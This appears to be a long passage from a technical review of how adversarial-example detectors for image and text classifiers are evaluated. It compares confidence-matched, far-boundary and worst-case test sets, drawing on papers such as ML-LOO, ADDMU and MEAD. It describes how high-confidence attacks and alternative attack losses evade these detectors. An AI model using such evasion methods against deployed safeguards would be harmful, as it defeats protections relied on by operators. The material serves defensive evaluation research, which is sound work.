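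Finally, they made examples on one classifier and tested them on another. The detection rate for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 rose with κ, from 1% at κ = 0 to 18% at κ = 40. But κ sets the margin only on the classifier under attack. The second classifier still labelled 96% of the κ = 0 images and 84% of the κ = 40 images correctly, so these detection rates were measured mostly on failed attacks. The published accuracies before and after detection imply that the detector caught essentially none of the successful attacks at κ = 0, and between 38% and 51% at the higher values. Higher confidence on the first classifier therefore made transferred examples easier to detect, although the successes at κ = 0 were only about 4% of the attempts.

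### A test set matched to the confidence of clean images

*ML-LOO* (2019) introduced a detector based on feature attribution, which estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The detector sets one pixel at a time to zero, records how far the predicted class's probability drops, and measures the spread of these drops. The spread tends to be larger for adversarial examples near the decision boundary, but this signal fails at the output layer for high-confidence examples. The detector therefore repeats the calculation for units in the middle layers and uses logistic regression to combine the results. *ML-LOO* argues that an altered image starts out close to its source and drifts away layer by layer, so the middle layers still contain signs of uncertainty when the output does not.

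To test this, they made a set of Carlini–Wagner examples with confidence similar to that of clean images. For each image, they drew the attack's confidence setting, κ, at random from the odd numbers 1 to 29. They compared the confidence distributions of clean and attacked images on the scale −log(1 − p), which still separates examples when the probability p is almost 1. Because they matched confidence through the attack setting, they did not have to discard successful examples.

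Matching the confidence of clean and attacked images keeps a detector from separating them by confidence alone. If the two distributions are identical, a detector that uses only confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, because a random attacked image is as likely to have higher confidence than a random clean image as lower. Any AUROC above 0.5 must then come from other information. The researchers show the match as a histogram and describe the distributions as comparable, so a small difference may remain. Attackers also have no particular reason to imitate the confidence of clean images, so the matched set is a useful controlled test but may not represent the population the detector is meant for.

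They trained four detectors on 1,000 matched examples and the corresponding clean images, using a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They tested the detectors on three sets made from other images, which were a matched set, a low-confidence set at κ = 0 and a high-confidence set at κ = 50. They then repeated the procedure with PGD, drawing the budget at random from 1/255 to 8/255 for training and for the mixed test set. The low and high PGD sets used budgets of 0.005 and 0.03, or about 1.3/255 and 7.7/255. The Mahalanobis detector in the table measures how far an image's hidden features lie from the average of each class, allowing for their spread.

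| Detector | Carlini–Wagner, matched | κ = 0 | κ = 50 | PGD, mixed | PGD, low | PGD, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and variation | 0.620 | 0.623 | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.606 | 0.834 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.649 | 0.445 | 0.816 | 0.812 | 0.578 | 0.935 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.966 | 0.813 | 0.578 | 0.962 |
| Feature attribution | 0.840 | 0.711 | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.767 | 0.996 |

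All four detectors did best on the high-confidence examples from both attacks. The neighbour-distance detector did worse than guessing at κ = 0.

The differences are larger at a practical detection threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis detector caught 90% of the κ = 50 examples, 14% of the matched ones and 10% of those at κ = 0. The feature-attribution detector caught 94%, 42% and 21%. Its lead was only 4 points on the κ = 50 examples but 28 points on the matched ones. An experimenter who used only κ = 50 could reasonably have concluded that the two detectors were about equally good.

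Detectors may score highly at κ = 50 partly because they can flag unusually high confidence, a shortcut that matching the confidence of adversarial and clean images removes. If κ values up to 29 produce the confidence of typical clean images, the classifier is probably more confident on adversarial images at κ = 50 than on most clean images.

### Which confidence the standard test used

The same paper has a more conventional table, for which the researchers trained and tested the detectors on each attack separately. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on the same network, the neighbour-distance detector has an AUROC of 0.990, far above any of its Carlini–Wagner scores in the previous table. The conventional table does not list κ.

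The density-and-variation detector has an AUROC of 0.623 and detection rates of 1%, 9% and 22%, at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, in both the conventional test and the κ = 0 test. Its scores for four other attacks also stay the same when the researchers change the training attack, so its ranking of images apparently did not depend on the training set. If so, the identical results mean that both tests used the same images, or at least equivalent ones, and the next table compares two ways of training a detector for the same test.

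| Detector | Conventional training (probably κ = 0) | Trained on matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Density and variation | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.990 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 0.641 |
| Feature attribution | 0.995 | 0.711 |

Judging by the same kind of match, the conventional PGD test probably used the high budget of 0.03. The conventional table would then combine low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples with high-confidence PGD examples. That difference in settings explains most of the gap between the density-and-variation detector's scores in the table, which are 0.834 against PGD and 0.623 against Carlini–Wagner. The detector scored 0.829 on Carlini–Wagner examples at κ = 50 and 0.606 on low-budget PGD examples, so the choice of attack hardly mattered when both were at a similar end of their range.

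Another table in the paper, on detectors trained on one attack and tested on another, has a similar problem. Its PGD results for the density-and-variation detector match those on the mixed-budget set, so the table apparently uses that set too. The neighbour-distance detector's score against PGD fell from 0.970 with conventional training to 0.763 after training on Carlini–Wagner examples, but the change of test set may account for part of the drop.

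### Selection in the training set and in the test set

The two papers seem to contradict each other about the neighbour-distance detector. As κ rises, its AUROC falls in Lu and colleagues' main experiment but increases in *ML-LOO*. Looking at the training sets alongside the results makes the difference clearer.

| Source and training examples | AUROC at κ = 0 | AUROC at the highest κ tested |
|---|---|---|
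| Lu and colleagues, same κ as in the test | 0.991 | 0.829 (κ = 40) |
| Lu and colleagues, five values from 0 to 40 | 0.842 | 0.821 (κ = 40) |
| *ML-LOO*, random values from 1 to 29 | 0.445 | 0.816 (κ = 50) |

The papers report nearly the same AUROC for high-confidence examples, 0.82 or 0.83, whatever the training set. Their results differ at κ = 0, where the AUROC depends on the share of training examples that also have κ = 0. Detection is nearly perfect when all of them do, mediocre when a fifth do, and worse than guessing when none do. The effect of confidence on this detector therefore depends on the training examples, even when the attack and dataset stay the same.

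A likely reason is that the detector combines one neighbour-distance estimate per layer using a single set of weights. If low- and high-confidence examples differ from clean images in different ways, weights that suit one group can fail on the other. The variation detector is the extreme case because it has only one measurement. Missing training examples cannot be the full explanation, though, because detectors also did poorly on the low PGD budget, which was within the training range. In that case, stronger attacks made up most of the training set and may have had the most influence on the weights.

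The two groups also used different classifiers, and Lu and colleagues' detector is trained to treat images with added random noise as harmless. Either difference could account for part of the gap at κ = 0. But the conventional result of 0.990 and the 0.445 come from the same paper and network, so a change of classifier cannot explain the drop between them.

Selection in the two sets can be separated with a formula. Let A(T, k) be the AUROC of a detector trained on set T and tested on examples with margin setting k. If a share wₖ of the test examples has each setting, and the clean images stay the same, the published AUROC is

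AUROC = Σₖ wₖ · A(T, k)

A rule about the test set changes the shares wₖ, which reweighting the test results can correct. A rule about the training set changes the values A(T, k), and reweighting can't show how the detector would have performed after different training.

The neighbour-distance detector's AUROC fell from 0.990 in the conventional test to 0.649 in the matched one. If the conventional test used κ = 0, changing the training set lowered the AUROC to 0.445, and changing the test set then raised it to 0.649. The matched test images were easier for the retrained detector than the κ = 0 images. Changing the test set first could split the drop differently between the two changes, but checking this would require testing the conventionally trained detector on the matched set.

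An experimenter can measure both effects by training one detector at each confidence level and another on a mixture of levels, then testing every detector at every level. The results form a grid with a row for each detector and a column for each test level. Lu and colleagues tested their separately trained detectors only on the diagonal, where the training and test levels match. The diagonal shows how well a detector can do if its designer guesses the attacker's setting correctly. Each row shows how one detector performs against different attacks, which is what an operator needs to know. A detector that learns only from clean images, such as one that sets a threshold on the effect of smoothing, needs only one row.

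### Confidence and the size of the alteration

In these experiments, a larger margin usually requires a larger alteration to the image, and a detector may respond to the alteration itself. Two results for the neighbour-distance detector on the same CIFAR-10 classifier show that confidence cannot be the only factor. Continuing BIM past the boundary raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.998, while raising κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0 to 40 lowered it from 0.991 to 0.829. The researchers retrained the detector for each test. The AUROC may have moved in opposite directions because the Carlini–Wagner attack keeps the alteration as small as it can and BIM does not.

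Experiments that vary an attack's budget cannot separate the two factors either. Yu and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' squeezing detector on ImageNet with attackers who were unaware of it. At a false positive rate of 5%, raising the limit on each pixel's change from 0.03 to 0.1 lowered the detection rate from 67% to 57% for PGD and from 30% to 1.4% for an attack that maximises the logit margin. Yu and colleagues note that the second attack takes images much further past the boundary, but the larger limit also permits a more visible change. Kalita and Singh's 2026 experiments with different PGD budgets have the same limitation.

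To isolate the effect of confidence, an experimenter can give every attack the same maximum alteration, vary only the required margin, and compare examples with similar alteration sizes. Some source images will not reach a high margin within the limit. Dropping them from only the high-confidence group would leave that group with mainly easily attacked images. The experimenter should therefore compare only source images on which the attack succeeded at every margin, and report how many images this excluded.

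## Test text detectors away from the decision boundary

Most attacks on text classifiers have no setting like κ. They change words or letters step by step and stop as soon as the label changes, so they mostly produce low-confidence examples. TextFooler, for instance, deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's output, then replaces those with similar words. Suppose a film review starts with a 98% probability of being positive, and successive replacements lower this to 85%, 62% and 41%. The attack stops there, with the wrong label at 59%. It can overshoot the decision boundary by no more than the effect of the last replacement.

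A detector can do well on adversarial examples near the decision boundary by flagging uncertain predictions. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *ADDMU* that several text detectors depend on this shortcut, and they propose also testing detectors on examples that the classifier labels with more confidence.

### Which adversarial texts the detectors caught

Yin and colleagues first tested the density detector, which Yoo and colleagues designed to flag texts with improbable hidden features. They attacked a classifier with TextFooler and with Pruthi, an attack that misspells words. For both attacks, the average gap between the classifier's two highest class probabilities was small on the examples the detector caught and large on those it missed. A second detector showed a similar pattern.

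Their later results support this diagnosis. They tested four attacks on four datasets. In 11 of the 16 combinations, flagging texts whose highest class probability was low gave a higher AUROC than the density detector.

Detectors also miss some attacked texts because the attack changed their meaning. In one film review, the BAE attack replaced "bright" with "bad", so the classifier's new label was correct. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to relabel attacked reviews from SST-2. The workers chose the opposite label for 60% of the BAE examples that the team's detector missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. If these shares hold for the whole test set, excluding the texts given the opposite label would raise the detection rate from 46% to about 65%. Evaluations of text detectors therefore need a rule for excluding texts whose meaning changed, as well as a rule about confidence.

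### How to make far-boundary texts

Yin and colleagues added one condition to each attack. The search now continues until

F(x′) ≠ F(x) and p(x′) ≥ ε

where p(x′) is the target-class confidence and ε is a minimum probability. The attack's usual limits on grammar and similarity still apply. They call the results far-boundary examples, and the ordinary ones regular examples.

They chose ε so that the average confidence on far-boundary examples roughly matched the average on clean texts. This gave ε = 0.9 for SST-2, AG News (news headlines) and Yelp (restaurant reviews), and ε = 0.7 for SNLI, where the classifier decides how one sentence relates to another.

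These examples are less extreme than their name suggests. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a logit margin of 2.2. With the four classes of AG News, a probability of 0.9 requires a margin of at least 2.2, and any margin of 3.3 or more guarantees it. On SNLI, which has three classes, the corresponding limits are 0.8 and 1.5. The image experiments with the Carlini–Wagner attack used values of κ up to 40 or 50.

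The far-boundary condition made little difference to TextFooler's success rate, which fell from 95.1% to 94.8% on SST-2 and from 97% to 91% on SNLI. Other attacks' rates fell proportionally more, from 74% to 51% for Pruthi on SNLI and from 14% to 10% for BAE on AG News. For these attacks, the regular and far-boundary sets come from partly different source texts, so differences in detection may not be due to confidence alone. Some far-boundary sets are also small, such as Pruthi's on Yelp, which has only 134 examples compared with 1,036 in the regular set.

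To check whether the longer search damaged the texts, Yin and colleagues examined 50 examples from each of three attacks on SST-2 and Yelp. They counted errors with a grammar checker and asked crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well each altered text preserved the original meaning.

| Dataset | Relative increase in errors, regular | Far-boundary | Meaning preserved, regular | Far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
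| SST-2 | 1.117 | 1.129 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| Yelp | 1.209 | 1.233 | 4.11 | 4.08 |

The differences are small, but the ratings do not measure how often the correct label changed. The relabelling experiment covered only regular examples, so the far-boundary sets could contain more texts whose new label is correct. The check also left out AG News and SNLI. In a far-boundary example from AG News, an investment over five years became one over five decades, which changes a fact but not the topic.

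### Results on regular and far-boundary texts

Yin and colleagues compared their detector, ADDMU, with five others. The first flags texts for which the classifier gives its top class a low probability, and the second is the density detector. The third, which they built for the comparison, measures whether a text is closer to training texts of another class than to those of its predicted class. The fourth, the perplexity detector, flags texts that a language model predicts poorly. The fifth, the word-frequency detector, replaces rare words with common ones and measures the change in the classifier's confidence.

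ADDMU combines two kinds of uncertainty. It measures model uncertainty by running the classifier ten times with random units switched off and taking the variance of the class probabilities. It measures data uncertainty by hiding random words in up to 100 copies of the text and averaging 1 − p, where p is the probability of the originally predicted class. It then converts each measurement into a p-value, the share of clean training texts with at least as high a value, adds the logarithms of the two p-values, and treats a low sum as suspicious. The idea is that a classifier can give its prediction a high probability and still change that prediction easily when a few words or units are missing.

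The next table shows results for BERT averaged over the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, at a false positive rate of 10%. The word-frequency detector's averages cover only the eight combinations with word-level attacks, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Detector | Detection rate, regular | Far-boundary | AUROC, regular | Far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 66% | 47% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
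| Density | 64% | 45% | 0.870 | 0.829 |
| Class distance | 64% | 45% | 0.856 | 0.809 |
| Perplexity | 41% | 44% | 0.771 | 0.785 |
| Word frequency | 56% | 56% | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| ADDMU | 74% | 66% | 0.907 | 0.889 |

The density and class-distance detectors lose almost exactly as much performance as the top-probability detector, which we would expect if all three respond mainly to the classifier's uncertainty. The detectors based on perplexity and word frequency, which describe the text itself, maintain their performance.

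The change is large enough to reverse the detectors' rankings. Against TextFooler on SST-2, the density detector caught 63% of regular examples and the perplexity detector 31%. On far-boundary examples, the rates were 32% and 42%. Together with TextFooler's success rates, these figures imply that the share of attacks that succeed undetected rises from 35% to 65% with the density detector, but only from 31% to 36% with ADDMU.

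The averages also hide large differences between attacks. On Yelp, the density detector's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% against TextFooler but hardly changed against BAE (65% and 66%).

ADDMU also performs worse on far-boundary examples. Yin and colleagues write that it keeps more than 90% of its performance on them, which is true of its AUROC in every combination but of its detection rate in only half. Against TextBugger, another attack that alters letters, its detection rate on SST-2 fell from 73% to 51%. The comparison also favored ADDMU because Yin and colleagues chose its settings using 100 attacked texts per dataset, whereas the density detector used its published settings.

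Masking random words accounts for some of ADDMU's resilience. When Yin and colleagues averaged the density detector's score over partly masked copies of each text, its detection rate on TextFooler examples far from the decision boundary rose from 72% to 91% on AG News and from 32% to 62% on Yelp. On SNLI it fell from 43% to 38%, perhaps because masking a word in such short sentences often changes how the two sentences relate.

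### Are the older detectors worse than random?

Yin and colleagues conclude that existing detectors do "worse than random guess" on far-boundary examples. They base this on F1 and take 50% as the score for guessing, but that figure is wrong for their test.

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts. If D is the detection rate and f the false positive rate, precision is D / (D + f), and

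F1 = 2D / (1 + D + f)

A detector that guesses flags the same share of both groups, so its detection rate D equals its false positive rate f, and F1 = 2f / (1 + 2f). If it flags half of all texts, its F1 is 50%. But Yin and colleagues set every threshold at a false positive rate of 10%, where guessing gives an F1 of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. An F1 of 50% at this threshold requires a detection rate of 37%, almost four times the 10% that guessing achieves.

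One of their results confirms the lower baseline. Against far-boundary Pruthi examples on SNLI, the top-probability detector caught 10.2% and had an F1 of 17.0%. This detection rate is the lowest in their main results and practically the same as guessing at that threshold. The AUROC was still 0.645.

The density detector's F1 on far-boundary examples was 45% for TextFooler on SST-2 and 31% for Pruthi, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.726. Its lowest AUROC in the 16 far-boundary tests was 0.725. On Yelp, the class-distance detector exceeded the mistaken baseline, with F1 scores of 64% for TextFooler and 55% for Pruthi.

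In a separate experiment with a small recurrent network instead of BERT, the density detector's F1 on regular TextFooler examples was 15.6%, slightly below the correct baseline. On far-boundary examples, its F1 rose to 24.0%. Proximity to the boundary therefore does not help this detector on every classifier.

The density detector still has a serious weakness. At a practical detection threshold, it misses more than half of the far-boundary examples on average, which a reader would not expect from the regular results.

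### Why detection rates fall more than AUROC

On average, the density detector's detection rate fell by 18 percentage points, but its AUROC fell by only 4 points. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues matched the average confidence for clean and adversarial texts, which can be equal even when the distributions differ.

Suppose a classifier gives 90% of clean texts a confidence of 0.999 and the other 10% a confidence of 0.55, for an average of about 0.954. If every adversarial text has a confidence of 0.954, the two averages match to three decimal places. A top-probability detector, which flags texts with low confidence, ranks each adversarial text as more suspicious than 90% of the clean ones, so its AUROC is 0.90. But it ranks the clean texts at 0.55 as the most suspicious of all, so at any false positive rate below 10% it catches no adversarial texts.

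Real distributions are less tidy, but the top-probability detector's results on SST-2 show a similar pattern. It caught 31% of far-boundary TextFooler examples and had an AUROC of 0.819, so confidence still separates adversarial examples from clean ones. Matching the whole distribution, as *ML-LOO* tried to do for images, would remove more of the shortcut.

The new stopping rule may create another shortcut. A search that stops once confidence reaches 0.9 tends to leave examples slightly above 0.9, just as the ordinary search leaves them slightly above the decision boundary. The three far-boundary examples that Yin and colleagues print have confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. Drawing ε at random for each text would spread the examples out and make the shortcut harder to exploit.

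### Yoo and colleagues' stronger attacks

Yoo and colleagues had already tried the same idea in 2022, to simulate an attacker who knows roughly how the density detector works. They extended TextFooler and PWWS to continue until the wrong class had a probability above 0.9, but tested them only on IMDB film reviews. The next table gives the AUROC on the stronger attacks, with the change from the regular attacks in brackets. The simple Gaussian detector is a version of the density detector that does not remove outliers or uninformative features first.

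| Detector | TextFooler, BERT | TextFooler, RoBERTa | PWWS, BERT | PWWS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.947 (−0.030) | 0.929 (−0.050) | 0.924 (−0.028) | 0.920 (−0.052) |
| Simple Gaussian | 0.930 (−0.015) | 0.904 (−0.036) | 0.907 (−0.017) | 0.901 (−0.032) |
| Perplexity | 0.790 (+0.021) | 0.844 (+0.060) | 0.737 (+0.020) | 0.817 (+0.056) |
| Word frequency | 0.879 (+0.008) | 0.905 (+0.025) | 0.922 (+0.014) | 0.953 (+0.017) |

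The stronger attacks replace more words, which gives the perplexity and word-frequency detectors more changes to detect. Against PWWS on RoBERTa, the word-frequency detector overtook the density detector. The attacks also need more queries. For TextFooler on RoBERTa, the average rose from 625 to 786 per review.

Yoo and colleagues partly repaired the density detector by briefly training the classifier to be uncertain about 80 regular adversarial examples. This raised the detector's AUROC on the stronger attacks to between 0.942 and 0.956. Anyone testing such a repair should generate new adversarial examples against the adjusted classifier, because the old ones may no longer fool it, or may do so with confidence below 0.9.

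They also tried an attack that pushes texts almost completely into the wrong class. It evaded the density detector, but the resulting texts had worse grammar, higher perplexity and more distortion of the original meaning. The loss of quality that Yin and colleagues measured at 0.9 confidence may therefore not stay small at higher confidence.

### Why the two papers disagree about severity

Yin and colleagues write that the problem is more severe than Yoo and colleagues reported, but the two papers' AUROC results largely agree. The density detector lost 1.4 to 6.9 points against TextFooler on BERT on Yin and colleagues' four datasets, and 3.0 points on IMDB.

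The main difference is in the measures they report. Yoo and colleagues give only the AUROC for their stronger attacks, while Yin and colleagues also give the detection rate and F1 at a false positive rate of 10%. On AG News, the density detector's AUROC fell by 4.5 points from 0.970, while its detection rate fell from 96% to 72%. Its AUROC on IMDB started at a similar 0.977, but Yoo and colleagues' table would not have shown a similar fall in detection rate there. Yin and colleagues made the fall look even worse by comparing F1 with 50%.

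The choice of dataset also affects the results. On SST-2, where the reviews are short, the density detector caught only 63% of regular TextFooler examples before their confidence was raised. Yoo and colleagues had found a similar rate on SST-2 (66%) but did not test their stronger attacks on it.

The Yelp results are harder to reconcile. Yoo and colleagues reported that the density detector caught 98% of regular TextFooler examples on BERT, but Yin and colleagues measured 72%. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the detector in *RTD-Guard* and measured 96%. Yin and colleagues' classifier was 96.3% accurate on Yelp and Zhu and colleagues' was 98.3%, so the classifiers or the test texts probably differed. The 26-point gap between the two 2022 papers on regular examples is larger than the density detector's average loss on far-boundary ones. The detector's 32% detection rate on far-boundary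 TextFooler examples from Yelp may therefore partly reflect this unexplained difference in set-up.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Far-boundary tests are still not standard for text detectors. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested their detector on Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, using regular adversarial examples from four attacks on three datasets. The detector caught 96% to 100% of them at a false positive rate of 10%. The comparison includes the density, perplexity and word-frequency detectors but neither ADDMU nor a top-probability detector, so readers cannot tell how well flagging low confidence alone would have worked on the same texts.

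This matters because the new detector is based on the assumption that adversarial texts lie just past the decision boundary. The detector uses a language model trained to spot replaced words to pick the five most suspicious words in a text. It then hides those words and measures how much the probability p of the originally predicted class changes. The score is the square of that change, so the default detection threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change of 0.3.

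With two classes, a model's confidence on an adversarial text that starts at 0.57 must fall below 0.27 to trigger an alarm, a shift of 1.3 in the logit margin. Confidence that starts at 0.95 must fall below 0.65, a shift of 2.3. If hiding words shifts the logits equally in both cases, the high-confidence text is therefore harder to detect. But a far-boundary attack usually replaces more words, and hiding several of them could shift the logits more. ADDMU's results with hidden words do not settle which effect is larger. Against TextFooler, its data-uncertainty score alone caught 99% of regular and 97% of far-boundary examples on AG News, but 60% and 32% on SNLI.

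*Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts for each of 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, and notes that classifiers are often highly confident on adversarial inputs. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) tests three detectors on altered texts that trigger the detector even though the classifier still labels them correctly. This test measures how easily someone can make a detector untrustworthy, but not how well it catches confident errors.

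A far-boundary test requires too little extra computation to justify omitting it. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, requiring higher confidence raised TextFooler's average number of queries per text from 95 to 108 on SST-2 and from 476 to 496 on Yelp.

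## Build a test set that covers the range of attacks

A far-boundary set measures how well a detector catches adversarial examples that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. A full evaluation also needs examples mislabeled with low confidence, several kinds of attack, and a record of failed attacks.

### A procedure in five steps

1. State the intended population before running any attack. Name the classifier, the source inputs, the largest alteration allowed and what the attacker knows, in particular whether the attacker knows about the detector. This stops the experimenter from choosing a description afterwards that suits the surviving examples. The description may still be wrong, because nobody has a random sample of future attacks.

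2. Generate examples with several attacks, each at several logit margins or budgets, and include attacks that try to lower the detector's score. This removes the bias of a single stopping rule, but attacks that nobody ran are still missing, and so are the examples a badly implemented attack failed to find. *AttackBench*, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) introduces, helps with the choice of implementation by measuring how reliably each one finds small successful alterations within a fixed number of queries. When comparing detectors, the experimenter should give them all the same inputs and the same random starting points, as *GraphRectify* (2026) does with four attacks aimed at the detector.

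3. Keep every attempt, with its source input, attack settings, alteration size, logits and detector score. With no filter on the successes, the bias from selecting among them is zero. The earlier choice of source inputs still affects the result.

4. Report the number of attempts, the number of successes and the detection rate for each confidence group, using one detection threshold for all groups. Readers can then apply their own mix of attacks, and a large group cannot mask failures in a small one. Differences inside a group remain hidden, for instance between two attacks that reach the same margin. Small groups also give imprecise rates. With 100 examples, the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way.

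5. Report the worst case. For each source input, find the successful version with the lowest detector score, and count the input as detected only if the detector flags that version. This drops the assumption that the attacker picks a version at random. The result is still too optimistic if a stronger attack exists.

Results in *A Few Large Shifts* show why the third step should record the classifier's and the detector's decisions together. One classifier resisted the attack on 55.9% of images, and the detector's detection rate was 73.0%. If these outcomes were independent, the system would handle 88.1% of attacked images correctly, but the measured figure was 83.1%. The detector must therefore have flagged only about 62% of the images that fooled the classifier. With two less robust classifiers, assuming independence gave estimates that were too low, by 3 and 6 points.

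Parts of this procedure are becoming common. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), a detector paper, recommends that researchers attack each detector directly, check the alteration limits and report the attack's success rate. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) tests many budgets because a failed attack at a single budget can look like robustness.

### Take the worst case per input

Many papers list a result for each attack and treat the worst one as the worst case. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains why this can greatly understate the danger. Suppose a test set has two inputs, and each of two attacks fools the classifier on a different one. Each attack has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on both inputs. With n inputs and n attacks that each succeed on a different input, the highest rate for any one attack is 1/n, while the combined rate is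 100%.

Goodfellow calls the combined test "attack bundling". Evaluations of classifiers without detectors now often include it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports an accuracy that counts an image only if the classifier labels the clean version and all four attacked versions correctly.

### Four remedies compared

Researchers have proposed four ways to make a test set less dependent on one confidence level: sweeping κ, matching the confidence of clean data, adding a far-boundary set, and scoring the worst version of each input. These methods can give very different results for the same detector.

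The first row of the table repeats the detection rates of detectors A and B from the earlier example for low-, middle- and high-confidence examples. As before, 40%, 30% and 30% of an ordinary attack's successes fall in these groups. Suppose that 10%, 20% and 70% of clean inputs fall in the same groups, and that an attacker can turn any source input into an adversarial example in any of the three groups without changing that group's detection rate.

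| Remedy | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep κ | 40%, 70%, 95% | 95%, 60%, 20% |
| Match clean confidence | 84.5% | 35.5% |
| Ordinary set and far-boundary set | 65.5% and 95% | 62% and 20% |
| Worst version per input | 5% to 40% | 0% to 20% |

The last row contains ranges because group rates do not determine how often a detector catches all three versions of the same input. For A, the share of inputs with all three versions caught is at most 40%, the lowest group rate, and at least 40 + 70 + 95 − 200 = 5%, which occurs if A never misses more than one version of the same input. Finding the exact figure requires a test that links the versions of each input.

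Matching the confidence of adversarial examples to that of clean inputs, which *ML-LOO* did by drawing κ at random, works as a controlled test. But it hides A's weakness when used to summarize performance, because few clean inputs have low confidence. If A caught no low-confidence examples, its matched result would fall only from 84.5% to 80.5%. Yin and colleagues matched only the average confidence for text, which is an even looser condition.

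Detection rates grouped by confidence can hide differences between other groups of examples, such as those from different attacks, even when the groups have identical confidence distributions. Suppose two attacks produce the same spread of confidence, and a detector catches 98% of examples from one and 42% from the other. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the detection rate could be 70% at every confidence level, but an attacker could use only the second attack and be caught 42% of the time.

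A far-boundary set like the one in *ADDMU* exposes B's weakness but omits examples between the ordinary and the confident ones. On MNIST, the neighbour-distance detector that Lu and colleagues tested had its lowest AUROC at κ = 30, so testing only κ = 0 and κ = 40 would have missed that minimum. A sweep covers the intermediate examples if the attack has a margin setting. It also shows where a detector fails, which a worst-case score does not. The most informative combination is therefore a sweep with several attacks, plus the worst version of each input. Matching is better kept as a separate diagnostic test.

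### MEAD: every successful version must be caught

*MEAD* applies worst-case scoring to detectors. It fixes a distance measure and a maximum alteration, then runs a collection of attacks on each clean image. It runs the gradient attacks with four loss functions, which are the quantities an attack tries to increase. Increasing the cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true class. Increasing the Kullback–Leibler or Fisher–Rao loss moves the class probabilities away from those of the clean image. Increasing the Gini impurity spreads the probabilities out, which tends to leave images near the decision boundary.

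The experimenter discards every version that fails to fool the classifier and runs the detector on the rest. An image counts as detected only if the detector flags all its successful versions. If Vᵢ is the set of successful versions of image i, d the detector score and θ the detection threshold, the worst-case detection rate is

(1/M) · (number of images with min{d(x′) : x′ ∈ Vᵢ} > θ)

where M is the number of images with at least one successful version. The formula printed in *MEAD* also requires every attack to fool the classifier, which contradicts the paper's own description of the method.

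The researchers tested five detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows the false positive rate when a detector catches 95% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that limit the L1 distance, averaged over seven limits. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. The scene-statistics detector looks for disruptions in the statistical regularities of natural images.

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler | Fisher–Rao | Gini | All four |
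|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene statistics | 75.7% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 81.6% |
| Density and variation | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| Neighbour distance | 82.1% | 82.9% | 83.7% | 49.9% | 95.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 25.1% | 24.9% | 24.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| MagNet | 93.5% | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% |

The neighbour-distance detector does better than guessing against each loss separately but no better than guessing against all four together, presumably because the images that evade it differ from loss to loss. Feature squeezing looks useful until the attacker uses Gini impurity, probably because squeezing changes the class probabilities less when the classifier is already undecided.

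Feature squeezing does slightly better against all four losses together than against Gini impurity alone, even though adding an attack can never turn a missed image into a detected one. This happens because the two tests include different images. An image on which the Gini attack fails drops out of the Gini test, but it stays in the combined test if another loss succeeds, and the detector may catch that version easily. Fixing the set of images in advance and reporting the undetected success rate avoids this problem, because that rate's denominator does not depend on which attacks succeed.

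Averaged over all groups of attacks, the AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.52 to 0.93 on MNIST. Part of this weakness comes from how the detectors were trained and tested. The researchers trained the three detectors that need adversarial examples on a single PGD setting, so most of the test attacks were unfamiliar to those detectors. The L∞ tests also allow changes of up to 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. No detector or classifier could recover the original label of such an image. But *MEAD* also makes the test easier in one important way, because its attackers do not know about the detector.

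The worst-case score also depends on the number of attacks. If a detector catches each attacked version of an image independently with probability 0.9, it catches all of four versions 66% of the time and all of twelve only 28% of the time. The drop should be smaller in practice because versions of the same image are more alike than independence assumes. Even so, worst-case scores are comparable only if they come from the same attacks.

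### Classifiers that reject uncertain inputs

The simplest detector rejects any input for which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. An attack that stops at the decision boundary barely tests this defence, so in 2018 Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed the MaxConfidence procedure. The attacker targets each wrong class in turn, raises its probability as far as the budget allows, and keeps the input with the highest wrong-class confidence.

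The experimenter then varies the threshold and plots the success rate against the failure rate. The success rate is the share of clean inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly, and the failure rate is the share of attacked inputs that it accepts and labels wrongly. According to Goodfellow, an attacker working on a single input does not need to know the threshold if it is at least 0.5. Above that level, any wrong class that reaches the threshold must also be the top class. Below it, the version of the input with the highest wrong-class probability may be the wrong choice. For example, a version that gives a wrong class 0.45 still gets the correct label if the true class has 0.50, while a version that gives the wrong class only 0.40 is mislabeled if the true class has 0.30.

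MaxConfidence is itself a selection rule, suited to this defence. Against detector A, which catches 95% of high-confidence examples, it would select the versions that are easiest to detect. For other detectors, the equivalent rule is to keep the successful version with the lowest detector score.

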